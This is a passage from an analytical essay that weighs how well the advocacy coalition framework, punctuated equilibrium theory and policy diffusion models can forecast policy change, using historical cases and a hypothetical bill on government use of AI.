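Some of these weaknesses are old. Weible, Sabatier and McQueen's *Themes and Variations* (2009) reviewed 80 applications from nearly 20 years and found that scholars leave many of the framework's concepts unused, a finding the later review repeated. More recent work has mostly taken up other questions. Wesche, Hekkert and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the literature to learn how coalitions coordinate during a shift to sustainable technology. Jenkins-Smith and Weible's edited book *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2025) contains eleven new case studies and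 recommendations for adapting the framework. More case studies will help a forecaster only if some of them cover subsystems in which nothing happened.

### When is a change major?

Both hypotheses concern changes to the policy core, so testing them requires recognising such a change. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought the framework had a clear criterion for this, but scholars have seldom applied it. Across the 148 processes in the review, they labelled 28 changes major and 20 minor, and left the other 83 unlabelled.

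Knowing whether a change was major or minor is also less useful for guessing what preceded it than the framework's proponents hoped. They had linked external events with major change and learning with minor change. The reviewers found support for this, since external events accompanied 64% of major changes and learning accompanied 60% of minor ones. But these shares are only slightly higher than the shares for all changes, which were 60% for external events and 56% for learning.

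Howlett and Cashore (2007), in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics*, argue that the trouble starts with how scholars measure policy. They call this the "dependent variable problem", because the dependent variable is the outcome a theory is supposed to explain. They start from the political scientist Peter Hall's scheme, which sorts policy changes into three orders. In car pollution policy, tightening an emissions limit is a first-order change. Replacing the limit with an emissions tax is second-order, because it changes the instrument. A third-order change alters the goal, such as from cleaning up pollution to preventing it. Hall expected only third-order change to need a push from outside.

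Howlett and Cashore split the scheme further, into six elements that can change separately. Every policy has ends and means, and each can be abstract, intermediate or concrete. In forestry, the abstract end might be environmental protection, the intermediate end saving the habitat of a species, and the concrete end a protected strip of a certain width along each stream. The abstract means is a general preference for coercion or persuasion, the intermediate means is the choice of a tool such as a tax incentive, and the concrete means is the exact level at which officials set it.

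Two of their examples are hard to explain with any theory in which major change needs a shock. In the forests of the American Pacific Northwest, logging practices changed dramatically while the institutions stayed in place. An existing commitment to protect endangered species forced the change, much as a thermostat turns up the heating to hold a room at the same temperature. A scholar who looked only at goals would therefore call forest policy stable, even though the rules on what loggers may cut were transformed. In farm policy in the European Union, Canada and Australia, small adjustments over two decades added up to a new approach, without a major change in any single year.

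ACF proponents assign a component to the policy core if it spans the subsystem and matters throughout it, and treat it as secondary if it concerns only part of the subsystem. Whether the Continuity Bill changes the core therefore depends on where the analyst draws the subsystem's boundary. If the subsystem is the use of AI by government ministries, the bill changes the core. If it is national AI policy as a whole, the bill affects only one part of it and the change is minor. The shock hypothesis applies only in the first case, although the bill, its supporters and its opponents are the same in both.

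Suppose also that the bill passes and a later regulation defines "enough trained staff" as two people per ministry. The goal is now law, but the low staffing level leaves it with little effect, so both sides could claim to have won. PET's distributions avoid disputes over who won, but they are easier to build from budgets than from the text of a law. To test a forecast about the bill, an organisation would have to specify in advance a staffing level and the clauses that matter.

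### Who stays, and who can block

The framework's simplest forecast is that coalitions stay stable for about a decade, and the evidence for it is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some studies found stable membership and others found defections. Markard and colleagues (2015) found that coalitions in Swiss energy policy remained largely stable despite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Keith Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, a chapter that shares its title with Weible and Nohrstedt's, argues that most of the framework's hypotheses are relatively trivial and that there is still little evidence to confirm them. His criticism fits the hypothesis that members of a coalition largely agree on the policy core, which could hardly be false because proponents define a coalition partly by that agreement. The stability hypothesis is less trivial, because allies could drift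 apart within ten years and sometimes do. It is also useful, because an advocate can list supporters and opponents now and expect most of the list to hold for some time.

A stable lineup still doesn't identify the winner. In Switzerland the coalitions held while their members' beliefs shifted and became more varied, and by 2013 a majority of the actors supported the energy transition. Markard and colleagues took this as a sign that major policy change might be ahead, and in 2017 Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants. The forecast deserves some credit because few studies in this literature make one before the event. It was fairly safe, since the Swiss government had announced in 2011 that it meant to give up nuclear power, and it gave no date. But Markard and colleagues based it on the actors' current beliefs, which an advocacy organisation could also measure with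 a survey.

Swedish nuclear policy is a harder test, because several foreign accidents affected the same subsystem. Daniel Nohrstedt studied two of them in his dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Swedish leaders called a referendum on nuclear power. Government documents indicated that their reasons were mainly strategic and had less to do with learning from the accident. Parliament then decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the government decided not to speed up the phase-out. The opposing coalition's mobilisation could not explain that decision, and Nohrstedt found that learning and strategy explained it better.

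He did find that Swedish coalitions stayed stable over time, as the framework's proponents would expect. He also found temporary openings in the venues and in the structure of the coalitions, which an advocate using the framework would watch for, but concluded that they had not affected what the government did in either crisis. He thought the important factors were how intense and broad the political conflict was, how leaders calculated their advantage, and which past events they compared the crisis to. A later conference paper by Nohrstedt, *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, goes further and suggests that policy change after a shock is more improvised than most theories assume. If so, officials may choose something else even when a coalition has a text ready.

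The rest of Sweden's nuclear history follows elections more closely than accidents. In *The Will of the People?*, Holmberg and Hedberg (2017) report that parliament voted in 2010 to allow a new generation of reactors, with no accident to prompt it. They attribute new restrictions in 2014, three years after Fukushima, to a change of government that brought the Social Democrats and the Greens to power. By January 2023 another new government wanted to allow reactors on more sites, the start of what Pawlik and Zylka (2026) call the *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*.

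An ACF scholar can easily fit this into the framework, which counts a change of governing coalition as an external event. But this makes the shock hypothesis harder to test, because such events are common. Most democracies hold an election at least every five years, and shifts in the economy, public opinion and neighbouring subsystems also count. Only the requirement that a shock be "significant" keeps nearly every year from containing one, and the framework sets no threshold for significance. The invented example's figure of 80 years out of 100 may therefore be close to the real one.

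The Swedish record gives more support to the power hypothesis, since policy tended to reverse when governments changed. But it is not a clean test, because the hypothesis concerns the subsystem coalition that created a programme, which is not the same as a party in government. The Centre Party, for example, turned against nuclear power in the 1970s but sat in the government that opened the way to new reactors in 2010. The hypothesis also does not fit well with the newer pathways, because a dominant coalition that learns, or that strikes a bargain with its rivals, could rewrite the core of its own programme without losing power.

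An analyst who decides who was "in power" by looking at whose policy survived also risks circular reasoning. Heinmiller (2023), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, offers a way to avoid this by tying power to control of a veto player, a person or body that must agree before policy can change. Defenders of the existing policy can block major change as long as they control at least one veto player, and it becomes possible once they control none. An analyst can identify the veto players and who controls them before anyone votes.

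Suppose that the Continuity Bill needs the finance ministry's consent, and that the ministry belongs to the coalition that moved public services to AI to save money. The power hypothesis then clearly forecasts that the bill will fail, or pass without its core, as long as that coalition keeps the ministry. The forecast would be wrong if the ministry changed its position, which the organisation could check by asking people there. If the coalition loses the ministry, the hypothesis no longer gives a forecast. Whether the bill passes then depends on the six resources, which nobody knows how to add up. The hypothesis also assumes an existing programme defended by the coalition that founded it, which a field as young as AI policy may not have.

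## Can punctuated equilibrium theory say when policy will change suddenly?

ACF's firmest forecasts concern who can block a change. Punctuated equilibrium theory (PET) tries to explain why institutions that block nearly all change for decades sometimes rewrite a policy within a year or two. Germany kept its descent-based citizenship law of 1913 through the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic. In 1999 its parliament replaced that law with one that opened citizenship to children born and raised in the country, whatever their parents' origins. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) treats this as a typical case. PET's proponents have good evidence that policy as a whole changes in this way, but they can say much less about which policy will change next.

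### Why policy sticks and then jumps

Baumgartner and colleagues explain how limited attention shapes policy by borrowing a distinction between parallel and serial processing from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. Subsystems let a government handle thousands of issues in parallel. Its top institutions, which in the United States are Congress and the president, take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time.

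Some subsystems are policy monopolies, in which a single interest dominates. A monopoly depends on institutions that give certain people responsibility for the topic. It also depends on a policy image, the mix of fact and emotional appeal through which people understand the topic. When Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, few outsiders saw a reason to interfere. The nuclear monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

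Under negative feedback, a push for change meets resistance that mostly cancels it, while under positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely. For example, a newspaper runs stories because a committee is holding hearings, a second committee holds hearings because of the stories, and politicians who had ignored the subject want a say. In the United States, several committees and agencies can often claim the same topic, so the newcomers may overwhelm the specialists who used to control it. They may also set up new agencies, which remain after interest in the topic fades.

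Policy can change suddenly without anyone changing their values. Suppose a programme promotes economic growth but harms human rights. Legislators who care about both may consider only growth for years and vote for the programme. After a scandal draws their attention to human rights, the same legislators vote against it.

Institutional friction lengthens the delay before policy changes and makes the eventual change bigger. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, illustrate this with Social Security, the American public pension, which Congress had amended substantially in 1939. Over the next decade, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for further reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and committees held hearings. Members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, yet Congress enacted only two very minor adjustments before 1950. It then raised benefits by 77%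 and extended them to many more people. Inflation-adjusted spending, which had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the one after. An advocate who counted the bills in 1941 could reasonably have expected a major law soon, but it took nine more years.

### Crime policy in the late 1960s

The federal government had a modest role in American crime policy until the late 1960s. Jones and Baumgartner tracked three measures of attention to crime: stories in the *New York Times*, congressional hearings, and the share of people who told Gallup that crime was the country's most important problem. In the early 1960s, hearings and news coverage were declining slowly, even though crime began to rise faster in 1963. Around 1966, all three measures began rising together. Riots broke out in many cities, and in 1967 public concern jumped from 5% to 50% of its postwar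 peak. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice, adjusted for inflation, doubled between 1969 and 1972.

The three measures soon diverged again, but the federal government kept its new role. Spending levelled off in the mid-1970s, started rising again in 1982, and kept rising through the 1990s while crime fell.

Someone who watched the three measures of attention to crime through 1967 would have had perhaps a year's notice of the act and two years' notice of the money. Someone who watched only the crime rate might have expected action from 1963. In this case, attention was a better signal than the problem itself. But the Social Security case shows that attention is not a reliable signal, since plenty of it in 1941 led to almost nothing. Baumgartner and colleagues regard access to the top of national politics as necessary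 for a punctuation but not sufficient. They also say that nobody can identify which of the three measures was the primary cause, since each increased the others.

Jones and Baumgartner tried to predict attention and lawmaking statistically. For the economy, an equation based mainly on public concern and the ideology of members of Congress accounted for about 80% of the yearly variation in hearings. They found laws on the economy much harder to predict and could not build a satisfactory model of lawmaking on crime. Because they fitted the equations to past years, the 80% does not measure how well the equation forecasts. Still, the results suggest that an analyst can anticipate what Congress will discuss better than what it will enact.

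Forecasting a punctuation from attention would also require knowing what moves attention. Beyer and colleagues concede that research on PET is "still somewhat vague" about this. Scholars mostly rely on Kingdon's policy windows instead, which don't explain it either.

### Sixty budgets and a curve

PET's proponents have had more success with the overall pattern of changes than with their individual causes. Incrementalism, the older view that policy moves by small adjustments, implies that yearly changes follow the bell curve, also called the normal curve. *Policy Punctuations* adjusts this for budgets that grow with the economy. If a budget tends to grow by a fixed share g each year, and e again stands for the many small pushes up and down, then

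percentage change = g + e

The curve now centres on g instead of zero but keeps its shape. Under PET, we would expect a taller peak and fatter tails.

Kurtosis is the usual measure of this difference. For a set of yearly changes x with mean m,

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − m)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme changes great weight because it raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is. If a programme rises by about 7% in half the years of a century and falls by about 7% in the other half, its annual changes have a kurtosis of 1. If it instead stays flat for 98 years, rises by 50% once and falls by 50% once, its changes have the same variance but a kurtosis of 50.

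Baumgartner and colleagues tested the prediction on spending that Congress authorised from fiscal year 1947 to 2003. They started with the president's budget office's 76 spending categories, dropped 16 that were mainly financial, and adjusted the other 60 for inflation. The more than 3,000 yearly percentage changes formed a tall, thin peak near zero, with few moderate changes and many very large ones, including some increases of more than 160%. The distribution was far from a normal curve, even when they calculated that curve without the top 5% of outliers.

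The tail for increases is fat. The line that Jones and Baumgartner fitted to it implies that a rise of at least 100% is about half as common as a rise of at least 50%. If changes instead followed a normal curve centred on zero, and one in 44 were a rise of at least 50%, only about one in 30,000 would be a rise of at least 100%. Using the normal curve would therefore greatly understate the chance that a budget doubles.

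Other scholars have found the same shape in the budgets of American states, local governments and Texas school districts, and in national spending in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. By 2006, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, every study of public budgets had found it. The European results are important because scholars first developed PET to explain the American system, which *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Comparative Study of Policy Agendas* (Beyer, Breunig and colleagues, 2022) describes as a likely case for the theory. France is far more centralised, but its ministries' budgets have much the same shape.

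### More friction, fatter tails

Jones and Baumgartner also predicted that the harder it is for an institution to reach a decision, the more punctuated its output will be. A newspaper can switch to a new subject fairly easily, but a congressional committee has to agree to hold a hearing, and a law normally needs the approval of both houses and the president. They expected budgets to have the fattest tails, because a budget comes at the end of a long process with many opportunities to block a change. Their results for some of the main series were as follows.

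| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, for comparison | 3 |
| Votes in House elections | 3.7 |
| Stock prices (Dow Jones, daily) | 7.6 |
| Presidential executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 |
| Laws passed | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| Authorised spending, by category | 85.3 |

Budgets are clearly the most punctuated, but the middle of the ranking is out of order. Laws should have fatter tails than hearings, yet their kurtosis is lower, and executive orders rank below news coverage. Jones and Baumgartner consider kurtosis finicky because a few extreme values can change it a lot, so they also measured how quickly each tail thins out. For increases, this second measure gives the order they predicted, with laws more punctuated than hearings, and hearings more than news coverage.

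The prediction doesn't work as well for decreases. The book's 2004 manuscript reports the predicted order in both directions, but in the averages in its table, elections and news coverage have the fattest tails for decreases, where the theory predicts the thinnest. This comparison may not mean much, since Jones and Baumgartner warn that differences in measurement make elections and policy hard to compare directly.

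Category size also complicates the comparison between budgets and hearings. The researchers divided the budget into about 60 categories but sorted hearings and laws into 19 topics. PET's proponents expect finer categories to have fatter tails, and have found this within the budget data. Some of the gap between budgets and hearings may therefore come from category size rather than friction. Category size can't explain all of it, because total federal spending, which is a single series, has a kurtosis of about 60, although that series includes the Civil War and two world wars.

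Evidence from other countries supports the general idea. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and that the stage made more difference than the country. Within the United States, scholars have found that budget punctuations are milder in states with stronger governors, and that more bureaucratic school districts in Texas adjust their spending to their finances more smoothly. A forecaster could use such findings to judge where large jumps are more common, but not to predict when the next one will come.

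### Why the curve doesn't give dates

Suppose that each of 60 policy areas has a 5% chance of a punctuation in any year, and that the areas are independent. The chance that none of them has one in a given year is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. At least one punctuation occurs in about 95% of years, and the average is three a year. A forecaster who says that some policy will change dramatically next year will nearly always be right. But for any area named in advance, such as the use of AI in public services, the chance is 5% in a given year and about 40% over ten years.

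Real policy areas are not independent. Attention to one issue can spread to related issues or leave less time for others. Punctuations might then cluster, so that more years have none and more have several. The named area's average chance would still be 5%. To improve on that figure, the forecaster needs information about the area itself, such as whether hearings on it have suddenly increased.

PET's proponents accept this limit. Baumgartner and colleagues write that the theory "will not help us to make point-specific predictions for particular policy issues", because nobody can foresee when a punctuation will come or how it will turn out. They do expect some punctuation to be under way almost all the time, as in the example.

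Forecasts that ignore punctuations can look more accurate than they are. In a 1966 study, Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky found that simple rules described the budgets of American agencies well in most years. They also found years in which the rules broke down, but left those breaks out of their model.

Seismologists have a similar problem. They can't say when an earthquake will strike, but they know roughly how often earthquakes of each size occur, and engineers can design buildings accordingly. An organisation that supports the Continuity Bill could likewise plan for years of little movement and keep a full text ready in case an election or an AI incident suddenly makes a large change possible. But seismologists also know where the fault lines are, whereas PET gives only rough hints about which policy areas are most likely to change.

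### Could the theory have been wrong?

PET allows for both long stability and sudden change, so it can fit almost anything a single policy does. But its claim about distributions could have failed, and many earlier models of budgeting assumed a normal curve. Baumgartner and colleagues also said that if punctuations had appeared only at some levels of the budget, or only in some periods, they would have had to question whether PET applied to budgeting. The prediction about friction was riskier, and it has held up only in part.

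In case studies, however, scholars can disagree about whether a punctuation happened. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) gives an example from tobacco policy. In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 American states signed a settlement with the tobacco industry, and three scholars writing in the same issue of a journal in 2006 disagreed about whether this was a punctuation. David Givel studied the states' policies from 1990 to 2003, found that they still mostly favoured the industry, and concluded that the punctuation was only apparent. Robert Wood thought it was real, because the settlement brought lasting changes to how companies could make, sell and advertise tobacco. Jeff Worsham agreed with Wood, but argued that understanding the change required looking at a longer period, from 1945 to 2004.

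More facts about the settlement might not have resolved this disagreement, since the three scholars chose different periods and different signs of change. PET has no general threshold for a punctuation that they could have used to decide who was right. Shockley holds that each policy area has its own threshold, which scholars can find only by studying how policy in that area has developed. This approach may suit a historian, but it lets the analyst decide what counts as a punctuation after seeing the outcome.

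The three scholars also gave different causes. Givel pointed to the industry's lobbying power, Wood to a "tipping event", and Worsham to the gradual weakening of the old tobacco subsystem. Shockley describes these explanations as more or less ad hoc additions to PET, which he thinks describes how policy changes without explaining why. He traces this to the theory's origins in palaeontology. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1972 to describe a fossil record in which most species appear abruptly and then hardly change. They did not claim a new mechanism of evolution. Shockley proposes treating entrepreneurship as the missing cause of policy change, much as some economists use it to explain how markets change.

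Shockley's criticism goes a little too far. Limited attention and friction are causes, and they help explain why change comes in bursts. He accepts that they contribute to the pattern, but he wants a theory that links policy changes directly to objective needs. PET's proponents argue that this link is loose, so their theory could hardly provide a direct one. However, he is right that the theory doesn't explain why one policy changed and another did not. Adding entrepreneurs to it would improve its forecasts only if analysts could recognise the successful ones beforehand.

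The tobacco dispute is probably not unusual. In *What Is Known about Punctuated Equilibrium Theory?*, Kuhlmann and van der Heijden (2018) reviewed the empirical studies and found that they had revealed a great deal about particular cases, but that researchers had more often than not applied the theory selectively. In *Assessing Policy Process Knowledge*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2018) examined 153 articles on PET and two other theories of policy change. Most of the articles covered one case or a few, usually in Western countries. Researchers generally defined observable measures for only some of a theory's concepts, and defined them loosely. This makes it hard for a case to count against PET. A scholar who finds a burst of attention but no new policy image can, without being dishonest, write about the attention and leave out the image.

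The large datasets avoid some of these problems but have other weaknesses. Many of the figures above come from the Policy Agendas Project, whose researchers sort hearings, laws, news stories and spending by topic. The figure for laws measures changes in how many laws Congress passed on each topic. Ten trivial laws therefore count for more than one that transforms an industry, and a law that loosens the rules counts the same as one that tightens them. Budget data do record the size and direction of a change, but a new liability rule for AI companies could matter a great deal and barely appear in a budget. Shockley likewise objects that Jones and Baumgartner explain changes in attention and effort better than changes in policy goals and instruments.

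### Other ways to get the same curve

Correctly predicting the shape of the curve may not confirm the explanation for it, because *Policy Punctuations* describes three processes that can each produce a tall peak and fat tails.

The first is a cascade, in which people respond to one another more than to the outside world. Once a few politicians take up an issue, others copy them, so a minor event can lead to a major change.

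The political scientist John Padgett described the second process, a sieve, in 1980. An official starts from the current budget and considers options that are further and further from it until one is acceptable. If p is the chance that an option is acceptable on its merits, and k is the chance that it is acceptable in the current fiscal climate, then

chance of accepting the option = p × k

The official stops close to the current budget when both chances are high. If either is low, the official rejects many options and may end up far from the current budget.

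The third process is friction. Jones and Baumgartner simulated it with a million random signals drawn from a normal curve. Their simulated government responded fully when the pressure passed a threshold, but only partly when it fell below. The ignored part of each signal carried over, adding to later signals that pointed the same way and offsetting those that pointed the other way. With substantial friction, the responses always had fat tails. Without friction, their kurtosis returned to 3, the value for a normal curve.

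A simpler simulation had the same result without any friction. Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators of a problem, and distorted them so that no indicator followed a normal curve. When policymakers gave all five equal weight, their responses were still close to normally distributed. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, kurtosis rose to 5.65 and the tails of the distribution grew fatter.

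Friction and cascades can operate together, and the curve does not show which matters more. If friction matters more, an advocate should look for strong demands that the government has failed to meet for years. If cascades matter more, it would be better to watch which politicians the others tend to follow.

Fat tails could also come from fairly ordinary budgeting. For example, the yearly changes in each of 60 programmes might follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2% for 54 programmes and 20% for the other six. If an analyst pooled all the changes, their kurtosis would be about 25. *Policy Punctuations* notes that combining programmes with different variances makes the tails fatter.

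The same thing can happen over time if one year in ten is much more turbulent than the rest. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, found that the variance of inputs such as answers to opinion surveys differs between periods. A government that responded to such inputs in exact proportion could still produce fat tails. This is a problem for Jones and Baumgartner's (2005) claim that incrementalism "logically must yield a normal distribution of outcomes". Their simulation with five indicators did not address it, because the inputs had constant variance.

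Desmarais's finding makes the shape of the curve weaker evidence for limited attention and friction. The huge changes in the budget data still happened, whatever their cause, so policy does not always change a little at a time. The comparison between institutions is better evidence for limited attention and friction, because a turbulent period should affect hearings as well as budgets, yet budgets have much fatter tails. That comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had used categories of the same size.

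Researchers could use the same data for a test closer to what a forecaster needs. They could define a surge of attention in advance, such as a doubling of hearings on a topic within two years, and find every surge since 1947. They could then count how often spending on the topic changed by more than half in the next three years, and compare this with topics that had no surge. If spending changed this much after 20% of surges, but in only 5% of cases without one, an organisation would have good reason to follow hearings closely, even though most surges would not be followed by such a change. If both figures were about 5%, crime policy in the 1960s would be a poor guide to other cases.

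## Can diffusion models say which governments will copy a policy?

PET's proponents expect that some policy will soon change sharply, but can't say which. Diffusion researchers start with more information because they study policies that at least one government has already adopted. Suppose one province passes its own version of the Continuity Bill. An organisation that wants more such laws would like to know which province is likely to be next, and whether the first province's example will influence it. Diffusion models can estimate each province's chance of adopting the law in a given year. Those chances are usually low, though, and a model can fit past adoptions well without showing that any government influenced another.

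### Why one government follows another

Researchers describe four kinds of influence: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Governments can compete for customers as well as investment. A state might start a lottery, for example, because its residents are driving across the border to buy tickets. Imitation differs from learning in that officials copy a popular policy or a respected government without waiting for results. Coercion can be financial, as when the US federal government tied highway funding in the 1960s to state laws requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets.

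An advocacy organisation would respond to each mechanism differently. If provinces learn from one another, the organisation should help the first province to pass the law measure what it achieved and publish the findings. If they imitate, it may matter more that the first adopter is a province others admire. If they act only under pressure, the organisation should probably talk to the national government.

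Adoption dates alone rarely show why governments adopted the same policy. Suppose three neighbouring provinces pass the same law in three successive years. The later two may have studied the first one's results, worried about losing business to it, or simply copied it. Or all three may have acted independently, because the same contractor's software failed in each province and some legislatures took longer to respond. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, compares influence and independent action to two kinds of disease outbreak, those that pass from person to person and those in which everyone falls ill from the same contaminated source.

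Similar governments may also adopt the same policies at about the same time without any shared event. DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* and found that before 2000, states tended to adopt laws that nearby states already had. Learning, competition and similar preferences could each explain this pattern. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* likewise warns that these mechanisms can be hard to tell apart, both in forming hypotheses and in testing them.

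Researchers can learn more about why a policy spread if they know more than the adoption dates. For instance, if governments copy successful policies more often than failures, that is evidence of learning, and Boushey cites research that found this pattern among American states. But most large datasets contain no measure of whether a policy worked.

A forecaster who only wants to know which province will adopt a policy next can ignore what causes the pattern of adoption, as long as that pattern continues. An organisation deciding where to work needs to know the cause, because if a shared shock produced the pattern, getting the policy adopted in one province won't help get it adopted in the next.

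### The yearly chance of adoption

Most diffusion studies use an event history model. The researcher follows each government from the time a policy becomes available until the government adopts it, and then drops that government from the data. For each year before that, the model estimates h, the chance that the government adopts this year, given that it has not yet done so. A common version is

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × (the government's own traits) + c × (earlier adopters)

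The traits might include wealth, ideology and which party is in power. "Earlier adopters" is often the number of bordering states that already have the policy. The ratio h / (1 − h) is the odds of adoption, and each additional adopter multiplies these odds by e^c.

Suppose a province has a 4% chance of passing the Continuity Bill this year, so the odds are 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042. A neighbour then passes it, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The new odds are 0.0625, and the new chance is 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 5.9%. Among 100 provinces in this position, about six would pass the bill within a year instead of four. If nothing else changed for ten years, a province's chance of passing it in that time would rise from 34% to 45%.

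An effect like this can be statistically significant, meaning that it would be unlikely to appear by luck alone, and still be of little help in predicting what one province will do. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, pooled data on 151 American state policies, with more than 62,000 observations, each covering one state in one year. One more bordering state that had adopted a policy multiplied a state's odds of adopting it by about 1.25, enough to raise a 4% chance to 4.9%. The estimate was eleven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. Yet with a 4.9% chance of adoption, a forecaster who predicted that a particular state would adopt the policy that year would be wrong about 95% of the time.

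The model is more useful for comparing governments whose situations differ a lot. In the same data, the average chance of adoption rose from 3% for a state with no bordering adopters to 14% for one with eight. An advocate could reasonably spend more time on the second state, though few states have eight neighbours, and it is rarer still for all eight to adopt first.

### Gradual and rapid spread

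Event history models concern individual governments. The Bass model, which comes from research on how new products spread among buyers, describes the whole group at once. Let F be the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is how fast the share is growing, and 1 − F is the share yet to adopt. The coefficient p represents influence from outside the group, such as a national law or a news story that reaches everyone. The coefficient q represents influence from earlier adopters, and this influence grows as F grows. When p is large, adoption starts fast and then slows. When p is small and q is large, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in an S-shaped curve.

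Boushey fitted the model to 81 policies that had spread among American states. For laws allowing charter schools, p was 0.018 and q was 0.625. At the start, when F is zero, the share of states with the policy grows at 1.8 percentage points a year. At the halfway point, the rate is (0.018 + 0.625 × 0.5) × 0.5, or about 16.5 points a year. Once 90% have adopted, it falls to about 5.8 points because few states are left to adopt.

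| Policy | Period | p (outside influence) | q (influence of earlier adopters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle helmet laws | 1967–85 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Amber Alert | 1999–2006 | 0.00 | 3.01 |
| Charter schools | 1991–2004 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 1981–2000 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Boushey attributes the high p for helmet laws to federal pressure. He interprets the very high q for Amber Alert, a system of public alerts about abducted children, as rapid imitation, and the low q for smoking bans as gradual imitation. As he expected, child welfare policies had a higher average q (1.28) than rules for licensing professions (0.27), which attract little public interest. But these groups contained only eight and five policies, and the differences between topics were not statistically significant at the usual level.

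The speed of spread doesn't identify its cause. If national news coverage of abducted children grew over several years, states could have responded to the coverage without watching one another, and the curve would look much the same. A 2003 federal law also provided for a national coordinator and grants for Amber Alert while the system was still spreading. In the Bass model, steadily growing outside pressure is counted as imitation (q) because the model assumes that outside influence (p) stays constant.

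The model also predicts only how many states will have adopted a policy by a given year, but not which ones, and even the number can be very uncertain. Using 20 years of data on restaurant smoking bans, Boushey estimated that 37 states would eventually adopt one, with a standard error of 12. The usual 95% range would run from 13 states to more than the 50 that exist. For helmet laws, even his best estimate was above 50, at 52.6 states. These weaknesses matter less for Boushey's purpose, which was to describe how policies had spread.

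### The policies that never spread

Boushey included only policies that at least 10 states had adopted, and earlier researchers often required 20. A minimum makes sense for studying the shape of an adoption curve, since two adoptions are too few to show one. But someone forecasting how far a new bill will spread doesn't know whether it will reach 10 states.

In an invented example, states introduce 100 new policies. Twenty of them spread to 30 of the 50 states, and the other 80 never spread beyond the state that introduced them. A researcher who studies only the 20 successes will find that the average state adopts 60% of policies, but across all 100 the average is under 14%. An advocate who relied on the 60% figure would be far too optimistic about the spread of a bill that one state has just passed.

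Even a dataset that included every failure would leave out much that an advocate cares about. *SPID*, by Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, presents the database of 728 state policies that DellaVigna and Kim used for most of their sample. It records the year each state adopted a policy, but not how strong the state's version was or whether the state later repealed it. A Continuity Act that required two trained people per ministry would count the same as one that required two hundred.

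### Neighbours on the map and in the party

Researchers also disagree about which states' adoptions to count. Bordering states are the traditional choice. In DellaVigna and Kim's data, proximity was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law from the 1950s to the 1990s, but since 2000 the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows the change. When states first joined it in the 1960s, how their residents voted did not predict when they joined. The Affordable Care Act later let states extend the programme, with the federal government paying nearly all of the cost. This time, a state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it would do so. The states that held out had more people who would have benefited, so a difference in need can't explain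 the pattern.

The apparent effect of party control could still reflect something else, such as voters' preferences, so DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' views and of migration between states. The effect of geography fell by nearly half, while the effect of party control hardly changed. They also found that when one party gained the governorship and both houses of the legislature in the last two decades, the state became more likely to pass laws that the party favoured. Earlier gains of this kind had no detectable effect.

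A model fitted in 2000 to the previous 50 years of data would have relied on geography just as party was becoming more important. More data from the same period would not have helped. A forecaster can reduce this risk by giving recent years more weight, but then has fewer adoptions to learn from.

Party also seems to matter more than borders in Mexico. The national government gave the states full authority over the vehicle ownership tax in 2012, and some have kept it while others have cut or abolished it. In *Beyond free riding or free racing*, Benton (2026) studied revenue from the tax in all 32 states between 2008 and 2024. The states already knew how to collect it and roughly how much it would raise, so differences in administrative skill were unlikely to explain their choices. A state's revenue from the tax tended to rise and fall with that of states whose governors belonged to the same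 party. Benton found no reliable effect from bordering states on their own.

The party effect was strongest where bordering states left their taxes roughly unchanged, and too weak to detect where they were cutting heavily. Benton had predicted the opposite, that governors would follow their party colleagues most closely where bordering states were also cutting the tax. She suggests that deep cuts in bordering states may create so much competitive pressure that governors give less attention to their party, but she offers this only as an idea for others to test.

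The Mexican results would be of limited use to a forecaster. The models accounted for only about 8% of the variation in yearly changes. They also cannot easily separate party influence from shocks that hit all states at once. One party held an average of 59% of the governorships each year, so for most governors, the actions of their party colleagues were close to those of the whole country. When Benton controlled for everything that affected all states in a given year, much of the party effect disappeared, but it still depended on bordering states.

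### How well can researchers predict state taxes?

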